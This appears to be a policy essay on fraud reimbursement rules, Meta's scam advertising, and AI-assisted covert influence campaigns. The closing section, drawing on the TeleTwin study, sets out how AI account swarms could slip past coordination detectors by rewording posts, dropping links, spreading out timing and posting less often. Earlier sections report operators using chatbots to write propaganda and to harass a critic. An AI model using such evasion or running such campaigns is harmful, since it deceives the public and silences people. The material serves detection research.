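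Some of the gap comes from how scams are dated. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many claims closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule. Frontier Economics dated each scam by its payment and, for a consistent comparison, counted only those reported within six months. UK Finance (2026) objected that this misses slow-developing investment and romance scams, which it says are growing fast.

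The objection is fair, but slower scams probably did not grow enough to cancel the fall. In the 2023 data, cases within the six-month limit made up 80% of the reported value. That implies roughly £90 million a year in slower scams, which would have had to grow by more than 80% to offset a £73 million reduction.

According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), the number of APP cases rose by 25% to 138,345 in the first half of 2026. About 69% of them were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for something that never arrives. People notice those quickly, so few of the cases can date from before the rule. But this count, from UK Finance, includes international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover, and the regulator's narrower count of eligible claims has been fairly steady. The fall in the first year looks real, but there is no good evidence that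 total APP fraud has stayed down.

It is also unclear how much of that fall the rule caused, because it applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. The best evidence is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. The incentive would predict this, because the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose under the new rule. But a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and regulators were already pressing the weaker firms.

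Interviews provide some of the missing evidence. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in new fraud controls, after its chief executive ordered a review. Banks that already repaid customers mostly said the rule had sped up existing plans. The regulator commissioned this evaluation of its own policy, and the firms had reasons to present themselves well, but the difference between the two groups is what one would expect if the rule mattered.

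Some of the fraud also moved. Losses on international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after staying fairly stable for three years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though that growth began well before the rule. This displacement could cancel most of the gain:

| Yearly effect, in £ million | Low estimate | High estimate |
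| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in measured fraud | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −56 | −44 |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | 18 | 18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 | −39 |
| Net benefit | −4 | 8 |

Frontier Economics still considers the rule worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it and because victims suffer distress that the table leaves out. Both points are reasonable, but neither is quantified. The table also omits repayment, because it only moves a loss from the victim to the firms. The criminal usually keeps the money, as sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims.

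### Careless customers and blocked payments

So far there is little sign that people who expect a refund take less care or invent scams to claim one, as banks had warned they would. Firms have rejected 3% of claims for lack of caution, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. They rejected 0.5% of claims by value as invented.

However, rejections are a poor measure of carelessness. Firms told Frontier Economics that they find the caution exception hard to use even when they think a customer was reckless, and one firm rejected over a quarter of its claims on that ground while others rejected none. A few also suspected more false claims than they could prove. The stronger evidence is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. But such low awareness also means the objection hasn't been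 properly tested yet. Carelessness would probably show up first in small purchase scams, which have grown recently.

The other worry is that banks will block honest payments to protect themselves. This is hard to avoid because fraud is so rare. In the first year of the rule, scams made up £116 of every £1 million sent. Suppose a bank's software stopped 80% of the scam money and wrongly held only 0.1% of the rest. For every £1 million sent, it would hold £93 of scam payments and about £1,000 of honest ones.

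Frontier Economics found that firms had added friction mainly to riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of instant payments kept growing. Growth in total payments is weak evidence about the harm to the few people whose payments are held up. Before the rule, the regulator estimated that delays and extra checks would cost £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that from the figures in the table above gives a net result between a £29 million loss and a £2 million gain. Whether the rule pays for itself therefore depends heavily on how much fraud would have grown without it, which nobody can measure.

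The costs also fall unevenly across firms. Total repayments across the industry hardly changed, because higher repayment rates offset lower fraud, but at one firm the extra repayments came to 2.6% of revenue. That could give a small payment company a reason to turn away risky customers. The regulator planned to hold a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes to the scheme, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

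### Singapore and Australia divide the loss differently

British banks complain that they alone must repay, although most scams start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of APP cases began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks, and each group accounted for a third of the losses. A platform that removes one fraudulent advertisement may protect thousands of people, whereas a bank has to catch each payment separately. Still, the place where a scam starts isn't necessarily the cheapest place to stop it. Two other countries have brought more industries into their schemes.

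| | Britain | Singapore | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can owe the victim money | Sending and receiving payment firms | Banks and other payment firms, then phone companies | Banks, phone companies and some digital platforms |
| When they owe it | In most eligible cases, even if they did nothing wrong | If they broke a listed duty | If they broke their duties under the law |
| Payments the victim chose to make | Covered | Not covered | Can be covered |

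Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers phishing in which a criminal obtains a customer's login details and then makes the payment. For example, it requires banks to impose a 12-hour wait before a newly activated login token can carry out high-risk transactions, and phone companies to filter text messages for known malicious links. The bank bears the loss if it failed in any of its duties, and the phone company bears it if only the phone company failed. If both met all their duties, the customer receives no compensation under the framework.

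A list like this sets out exactly what companies must do and keeps customers careful, but it gives a bank little financial reason to do more than the list requires. It also leaves out frauds in which the victim sends the money, which cloned voices and well-written messages make easier. Passkeys would prevent much of the fraud that the framework covers.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies in industries that the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. This approach comes closest to the least-cost-avoider principle, because the law can hold liable whichever company was best placed to act. But victims face uncertainty because they have no automatic right to a refund. To win compensation from a platform, a victim might have to show that the platform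 had ignored warnings about an advertiser, and most of the evidence would be in the platform's records.

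## Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms

Email providers earn nothing from spam, so they have every reason to block it. An advertising platform earns money each time it shows a fraudulent advertisement, so it loses revenue by blocking one. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is the best-documented case, because the news agency Reuters obtained four years of its internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the resulting articles, which began appearing in November 2025.

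### What Meta's staff estimated

In late 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, such as illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. These higher-risk advertisements brought in about $7 billion a year.

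At those rates, the advertisers paid roughly $1,280 per million ad impressions. The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam brought in less than $8 per million emails. Fraudsters would be unlikely to keep paying Meta's prices unless each impression was worth far more to them than a spam email was to Storm's operators.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. If the software's probabilities are accurate, that threshold implies that banning one honest business is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. Sahami and colleagues set an even stricter threshold for their spam filter, but the same user bore the consequences of both kinds of error, a lost email or unwanted spam. Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, but other people can lose their savings when it misses a fraudster.

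If Meta suspected an advertiser of fraud but was less than 95% certain, it could let the advertiser stay and charge it higher prices. Meta blocked small advertisers only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders collected more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from reducing company revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million. Over six months, Meta earned about $3.5 billion from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk. The team could therefore have removed advertisements worth about 4% of that revenue, or less if it also blocked honest advertisers by mistake. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

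Stone called the documents a selective view and the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He declined to give a corrected figure, but said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025 and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A year later, Meta said it had removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams over the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

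The removal figures are weak evidence of how many scam advertisements people still see, and they will rise if fraudsters post more. The fall in user reports is better evidence, though people may have given up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that the company could have done more. These advertisers spent $18.4 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of it paid for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, after what a document called "follow-up from Zuck", and let new Chinese advertising agencies in again. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive,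 had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

Several policies changed at once, so the figures don't isolate the team's effect. But ten percentage points of Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, a large incentive for Meta to stop the team's work. In May 2025, staff traced $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in one month to 800 accounts. When asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies behind them, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high".

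### How an auction chooses an advertisement

When someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an automated auction to appear on their screen. A simplified auction could rank them like this:

Score = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoe shop | $1 | 1.5% | 1.5 cents |
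| Licensed broker | $2 | 1% | 2 cents |
| Fake investment scheme | $3 | 2% | 6 cents |

The fake scheme wins easily. It can bid high because it never has to deliver a product, and it attracts clicks because it can promise any return. If the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score of 2 cents, the scheme pays $1 per click.

Meta's "penalty bids" make suspected fraudsters pay more to win. If the platform halves the scheme's score to 3 cents, the scheme still wins but pays $2 per click. The user sees the same advertisement, and the platform earns twice as much from it. If the platform instead cuts the score by three-quarters, to 1.5 cents, the broker wins. A penalty therefore protects users only when it is large enough to make the fraudster lose or give up. Stone said tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, which suggests Meta's penalties pushed some suspects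 out.

The same predictions decide which advertisements each person sees. Meta's own staff noted that when a person clicks on one scam advertisement, the software shows them more, because it predicts they are more likely to click on another. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit over an instance of this, in which people who had already lost money to a cryptocurrency scam allegedly saw advertisements offering to recover it.

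### Ten versions of a bad advertisement

Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested the system by advertising a 10% weekly return, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. He rented accounts through agencies that knew the advertisements would break Meta's rules. Setting up each account cost $30 or less. Meta's AI tool, Advantage+, then offered ten variants of the advertisement. These had new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities, and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Horwitz declined them and published the original.

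The advertisements began running within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people, of whom more than three dozen got in touch. Horwitz had planned to spend about $300, which would be roughly $8 per enquiry.

If Horwitz had accepted the variants, Meta would have tested them and moved the money to whichever did best. If an average version gets clicks from 1% of viewers and the best of ten gets 2%, testing doubles the clicks for the same number of views. A fraudster no longer needs to know what persuades people. New pictures and wording also make it harder for a filter to recognise an advertisement it has already blocked, so blocking the advertiser makes more sense than blocking each version.

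Fake endorsements by famous people work especially well for investment scams, and AI makes them easy to produce. Platforms can look for them by comparing the faces in advertisements with photos of public figures, and Singapore requires some use of facial recognition for this purpose. But as with the voice-cloning companies' lists of politicians, this protects only people famous enough to be included. A platform's rules also limit what it catches. In April 2025, Meta's staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account in the name of Canada's prime minister and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta had removed the advertisements for other reasons.

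### Advertiser verification in Taiwan

A customer can buy most advertisements on Meta with little more than an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth, so a banned fraudster can return with a new account. Verification requires proof of identity, which is harder to replace. Meta has required verification for American political advertisements since 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as American activists in the 2016 election.

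Taiwan and Singapore made advertiser verification compulsory while most countries didn't, which provides a rough natural experiment. Taiwan began in 2023 with advertisers of financial products. Regulators were dissatisfied with Meta's response, so the next year they extended the rule to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply.

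| Who measured | What they measured | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | Investment scam advertisements | Down 96% |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | Advertisements impersonating someone | Down 94% |
| Meta | Scam advertisements immediately after verification began | Down by up to 29% |

Meta's 29% is probably closer to the effect of verification alone than the ministry's figures are. The ministry's figures cover the two types of scam that the government was trying hardest to stop, in a year when Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system and opened a website where citizens could report them.

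Meta staff also found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If this means twice as much per dollar spent, and if verified advertisers accounted for 55% of spending, as they did across Meta in 2024, giving all the unverified advertisers' slots to verified ones would cut problematic advertising by 31%. The other 69% would remain because some verified advertisers also break the rules.

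Criminals can get verified with stolen identities or AI-generated documents, or rent an account from someone who is already verified. Even so, the verification rule seems to make a difference, since Taiwan and Singapore were unavailable when Horwitz chose where to run the fake investment advertisements.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once. If a fraudster has $9,000 to spend across Taiwan, Japan and the United States, and verification blocks the campaign in Taiwan, Meta's software can spend the whole amount in the other two. Meta's experiments found that scam advertisements fell in Taiwan while users elsewhere saw more of them. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, and its staff wrote that the harm would also move to other countries.

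Here the platform's own software displaced the harm, without any effort from the criminal. Taiwan's residents were still better off, but the documents don't show how much of the harm moved elsewhere, so the worldwide benefit could be well below 29% of Taiwan's scams. Some campaigns are harder to move, since a fake endorsement by a Taiwanese celebrity would persuade few Brazilians, but AI can easily supply another face and language.

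Meta's staff concluded that advertiser verification would have to apply everywhere, because otherwise the scams would move to places without it. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue, or nearly $8 billion based on 2024 figures. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025, then cancelled the plan. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

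Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had covered more than 90% of them by 2025. A 2025 Meta review of online forums concluded that fraudsters found it easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Verification may explain part of the difference, but the companies differ in many other ways.

Regulators also need to choose their measures of success carefully. Japanese officials had been searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta's staff repeated the searches they expected officials to make and deleted the fraudulent results, until they found none for four days in a row. Japan didn't impose compulsory verification. Stone said the deletions also removed the advertisements from the platforms, so some users did benefit. But finding no scams in searches for popular terms doesn't show how common they are among the advertisements those searches miss. A random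 sample of the advertisements users see would be much harder to manipulate.

### Two European laws

Under the agreed text of the EU's Payment Services Regulation, published in *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (Council of the EU, 2026), large platforms would have to ask anyone advertising a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse advertisers who don't supply it. Banks would have to tell platforms about fraudulent content that leads to payment fraud. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* adds that a platform that knows about such content and fails to remove it would be liable to banks that have refunded the victims.

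This is weaker than it sounds. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) explains that the new right to a refund covers customers deceived by someone posing as their own bank, but not by a fake investment adviser. If a fake celebrity endorsement leads someone to invest, the bank may owe no refund and so have nothing to reclaim from the platform. Notice may also come too late, because victims of investment scams can take more than a year to report them, and by then the fraudster will be running different advertisements.

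The regulation isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so they are unlikely to take effect before autumn 2028.

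The Digital Services Act could have an effect sooner because it already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached it. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU. The Commission faulted Meta for failing to assess tactics such as AI-made impersonations of public figures and for doing too little to detect the fake accounts behind mass advertising. It suggested remedies including verifying advertisers and sharing warning signs with banks. Meta rejected the findings and can still contest them.

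A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 sales. That exceeds a full year of Meta's revenue from higher-risk scam advertisements. Meta had been expecting penalties of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, which is less than two months of that revenue. The maximum fine is based on worldwide sales, while verifying only European advertisers would cost a fraction of the estimate for verifying advertisers worldwide. A much smaller fine could therefore make verification in Europe cheaper than going without it.

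Singapore's police said in February 2024 that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been deceived through Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents, the authorities said they would broaden their verification rules, and they demanded a formal explanation from Meta.

### American lawsuits and the question of who wrote the advertisement

In the United States, the main obstacle to such claims is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish on them. The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta, argues that the law doesn't grant "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Facebook users who have taken a separate case to a federal appeals court argue that Meta can keep scammers out (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). In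 response to one suit, Meta said its terms don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026).

Meta's AI tools may weaken its legal defence. Three users from Florida, Georgia and Illinois allege that Meta actively helped to create, place and target fraudulent cryptocurrency advertisements (Kitson, 2026, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*). If Meta's software wrote the deceptive text, a court might decide that the content was partly Meta's. In Horwitz's test, for example, Advantage+ added a promise of "steady weekly income" that the reporter hadn't written. But no court had certified the users' case as a class action by October 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Meta Crypto Scam Ads Class Action Lawsuit*).

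Other plaintiffs may be less successful. Two financial professionals sued Meta after scammers impersonated them in advertisements for share-price manipulation schemes, but a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. Governments are also suing Meta, including the US Virgin Islands and Rhode Island, whose Attorney General's Office describes the case in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*.

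### Should platforms pay for the losses?

The main argument for liability is that platforms can often prevent these losses more cheaply than banks can. Meta deals with advertisers before their advertisements run, and it currently profits when it fails to act. A strategy document from November 2024 recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy, but Taiwan's threat of fines quickly achieved what regulators' earlier requests had not.

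Opponents of platform liability say it would fall on the wrong companies. *Shared Liability*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, stresses that payment firms are the ones that oversee and control the transactions. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, objected that the EU plan shifts responsibility from banks to platforms and conflicts with the Digital Services Act, according to Intelligent Fin.tech's *Experts express concerns over the EU Parliament Committee’s position*. Payment firms' control over transactions is a good reason to keep banks liable as well, but not to exempt platforms, because a bank can't see the advertisement that persuaded its customer. In Britain, the head of the payments regulator told MPs he wasn't sure a levy on platforms would make much difference and that he preferred practical steps to stop fraudulent approaches, according to Vixio.

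A more serious worry is that platforms would turn away honest businesses. Suppose a platform earns $500 from a typical advertiser and would owe $2,000 for each fraudulent one. It would be better off refusing anyone with more than a 25% chance of being a fraudster. If 100 advertisers each had a 30% chance of being fraudsters, it would reject about 70 honest businesses to stop about 30 fraudsters. The EU's version reduces this risk, because a platform becomes liable only after it learns of the fraud and fails to act. When a bank reports something, the platform would still have a reason to remove it without looking closely.

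Small advertisers would feel the cost of verification most. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If Meta passed that on, a bakery buying its first $50 advertisement would pay 40% extra, while a large retailer wouldn't notice. A $20 fee wouldn't deter a fraudster, so Meta could absorb it without weakening the check.

Verification also can't stop scams that don't use paid advertising. Meta estimated that users encounter 22 billion such scam attempts a day, more than the number of higher-risk advertisements. In one case, criminals hijacked a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and promoted a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. Dozens of people reported it, but the account stayed up for more than a month, and a former colleague lost C$40,000.

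For paid advertisements, new advertisers are the best place to start. According to a 2022 analysis by Meta, 70% of them were promoting scams, banned goods or shoddy products. With so many bad advertisers, even an imperfect check would wrongly stop few acceptable ones. If it stopped 80% of the bad advertisers and 10% of the others, it would stop 56 bad advertisers and 3 acceptable ones out of every 100. Those three could start advertising a few days later, after proving who they were.

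## Covert political campaigns: bans, takedowns and content labels

A platform can remove a fake investment scheme without knowing who runs it, because the offer itself is fraudulent. In a covert political campaign, the posts are often lawful and sometimes true, and the deception is about who is posting them. Meta (2026) describes a network run by ANO Dialog, a Russian state-linked organisation, which promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Russian presidential representative. Anyone may share those articles, but Meta removed the network because its operators used false identities.

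Unlike fraud, a covert political campaign has no payments from victims to count, so even its operators find success hard to measure. ANO Dialog's network ran surveys to find out whether Americans thought well of the representative. A big campaign can achieve very little. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of what Russia's Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

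### How investigators connect the accounts

Meta removes networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which means working together under false identities to mislead people. It bases these removals on behaviour rather than content, so it doesn't have to decide which political claims are true. The main clues are shared infrastructure, timing and account history.

Anthropic traced one covert operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites, each with invented journalists and a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake X accounts commented on the articles and shared them. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, but the operators had registered the domains from France within a ten-week period and ran every site from one hosting set-up. Most of the commenting accounts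 dated from June and July 2025. On 11 September, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Some of these clues have innocent explanations. Local newspapers with the same owner also share servers and publish the same agency story within minutes of each other. The invented journalists and fake commenters are much harder to explain innocently.

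Anthropic could also see the operators' instructions to rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, but it had to search the web to find out who was reading the articles. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic found had drawn little visible response.

### Judging reach with the breakout scale

Investigators often describe a campaign's reach using a scale that Ben Nimmo developed while at the research company Graphika, before he worked at Meta and OpenAI. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out his method, which relies on what outsiders can observe and doesn't require them to measure changes in beliefs.

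| Category | How far the campaign spread | Example, as rated by the AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | LKM's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Russian network Rybar |
| Four | Mainstream media | Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic |
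| Five | Celebrities amplify it | |
| Six | It provokes a policy response or a call for violence | |

The scale rates a campaign by the route its messages take, which is only loosely related to how many people see them. One AI-written tweet in the Rybar case had more than 150,000 views, but OpenAI gave a higher rating, the low end of Category Four, to a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina. Regional news sites had published some of that campaign's articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions.

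The radio case probably had a larger audience. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare scripts for a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The station broadcast the campaign's material daily. Anthropic could close the operator's account, but no social platform could take the station off the air.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't. For example, a campaign to frighten one dissident into silence can succeed even if only that dissident sees it.

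### The plan against Japan's prime minister

The Chinese campaign mentioned in the first section included both kinds of operation. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user's draft had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
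- sending politicians complaints about her stance on immigration from people posing as foreign residents
- stirring up anger about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- stirring up anger about American tariffs
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that covered every part of the plan except the one on Inner Mongolia and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

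The report named a hashtag that translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for it and found it on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes that matched the plan. OpenAI's models don't appear to have produced any of this material. One Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but it isn't clear which tool made them. In other reports, the user claimed that police teams in the same province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

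Hardly anyone saw the posts. The most-watched YouTube video had four views, the most-viewed Pixiv meme had 108, and the tweets typically had no likes, replies or shares. The user said the platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the investigators may have missed some of its activity.

The user also recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Operators usually have a reason to exaggerate their success, so this low figure is fairly believable. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said she was not familiar with the matter and saw no basis for the accusation, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*.

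Harassing individual critics may have done more damage. The user described provoking Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, into angry replies and then filing thousands of complaints about those replies. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of lookalike accounts. By late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors first. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. If they did, the operators deliberately caused a false positive, using X's defences to silence a real person.

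### Removing a network of 1,259 accounts

Meta's largest political takedown in the same report, by number of accounts, involved 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts run from Israel. The operator was probably a business working for several clients. The main accounts posed as news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Britain, Togo and Iran. Clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments beneath their posts so that Facebook and Instagram would show the posts to more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child".

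About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram and 32,500 followed its Facebook Pages. The network's own 1,044 Instagram accounts could make up at most about 0.4% of its Instagram followers. The rest might be real people or fake followers bought elsewhere. Meta's figures don't distinguish the two or show how many people read the posts.

Two other networks that Meta linked to Russia got very different results from advertising. One promoted an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute, with videos of AI-generated analysts. It spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had roughly 400 followers, or $16 each. The other spent $21,400 on campaigns in France and francophone Africa and had about 190,000 followers, or 11 cents each, though some may have found it without the advertisements. It avoided Meta's rules on political advertising by first running patriotic advertisements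 with no political content, so verifying political advertisers would not have caught it. Once people followed its Pages, it posted about politics to them for free.

### What bans and takedowns achieve

A ban can help other companies find the rest of a campaign. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts promoting the Burke Institute (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Information from OpenAI led Meta to the matching Facebook and Instagram accounts. Anthropic's investigation of the radio station began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian operations in Africa. Publicity also makes it harder for a firm such as LKM to present itself as an ordinary advertising agency.

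Exposure doesn't necessarily stop the operators. OpenAI reported on a Russian network called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described how the network had returned and was now also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first exposed in 2022, has lasted even longer. It disappeared from Meta's platforms for more than a month from late January 2026, then came back with the same tactics and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta doesn't claim to have caused the pause, but it does say that constant pressure has lowered the campaign's quality. Some evidence supports this. By late 2024, Doppelganger had been reduced to crude advertisements, most of which Meta says it blocked before anyone saw them. But the people behind it have also started several smaller campaigns with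 more varied material, which suggests they are adapting.

How much a takedown sets back an operator depends on what it removes. A Turkish company that used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and put each through a "warm-up" period before using it. Removing those accounts would waste that preparation, whereas banning the company from Claude leaves them in place. That is one reason Anthropic published technical details that other companies could use to find the accounts.

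Basic fake accounts are plentiful. Meta acted against 1.1 billion on Facebook in the last three months of 2025 and estimated that fakes still made up about 5% of daily users.

### Could a swarm of AI accounts go unnoticed?

People still directed most of these campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues warn of "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike, but a swarm could give each account its own slang and posting hours. It could also test which messages work.

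*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) reports that in October 2026 there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Meta found generative AI in every network it described that August, but it had identified them all through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works. This is clearly true for the networks it caught, but a network that left no such traces wouldn't be in its report.

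A better test needs campaigns whose members are known in advance. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, used a language model to build such campaigns and inserted them into real data from up to 195 public Telegram channels covering the Israel-Gaza and Israel-Iran conflicts. In a typical test, ten fake channels each published ten ordinary posts a day and four that pushed an invented story.

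| What the detector looks for | When it works | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical text | The channels copy one post | Each channel rewords it |
| Shared links | The posts carry the same link | The posts carry no link |
| Simultaneous posting | The channels post within five minutes | They spread posts over six hours |
| Similar meaning | Each channel makes four campaign posts a day | Each makes one vaguely worded campaign post a day |

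An operator with a language model can defeat the first three at almost no cost. The fourth is harder to evade. Software turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so an English post and its Russian translation get similar lists. The detector then counts the pairs of posts from two channels that closely match within six hours, and adjusts for how much the channels publish:

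score = matching pairs / √(posts by channel 1 × posts by channel 2)

Suppose two fake channels each publish 14 posts a day and four of them match. Their score is 4/14, or 0.29. If they cut back to one campaign post among 11, it falls to 1/11, or 0.09. Two honest news channels that each publish 100 posts a day and have ten matching pairs, because they cover the same events, score 0.10. The quieter campaign now looks less suspicious than the news. (These numbers are invented, and the full method adds up each channel's five strongest links.)

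The experiment produced the same pattern. Comparing posts by meaning distinguished fake channels from real ones almost perfectly in every campaign with four posts a day, even when half the fake channels wrote in Russian. In campaigns with one vague post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found an average of at most one fake channel.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more fake channels but also flags many real ones. In the hardest case, the threshold that caught eight of the ten fake channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. That would be about 32 channels if all 195 were active, or four real channels for every fake one caught. The mistakes were also politically uneven. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared words, flagged five of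 the eight Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. Channels that relay the same official sources look coordinated, so a platform that removed accounts on this evidence alone could silence one side of a conflict more than another.

If a channel's detection makes fake accounts post once a day instead of four times, a campaign needs four times as many accounts to publish the same amount. Detection can therefore limit a swarm's volume even when it can't find every member.

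Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors on simulated platforms. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this, with AI agents writing the ordinary posts, and every detector failed. The agents' posts were so similar that a typical honest channel scored about 40 times as high as in the real data. Simulations therefore need much more varied agents to show how a detector would perform. If real users come to rely on the same few models for their posts, genuine conversation might also become uniform enough to hide a campaign.

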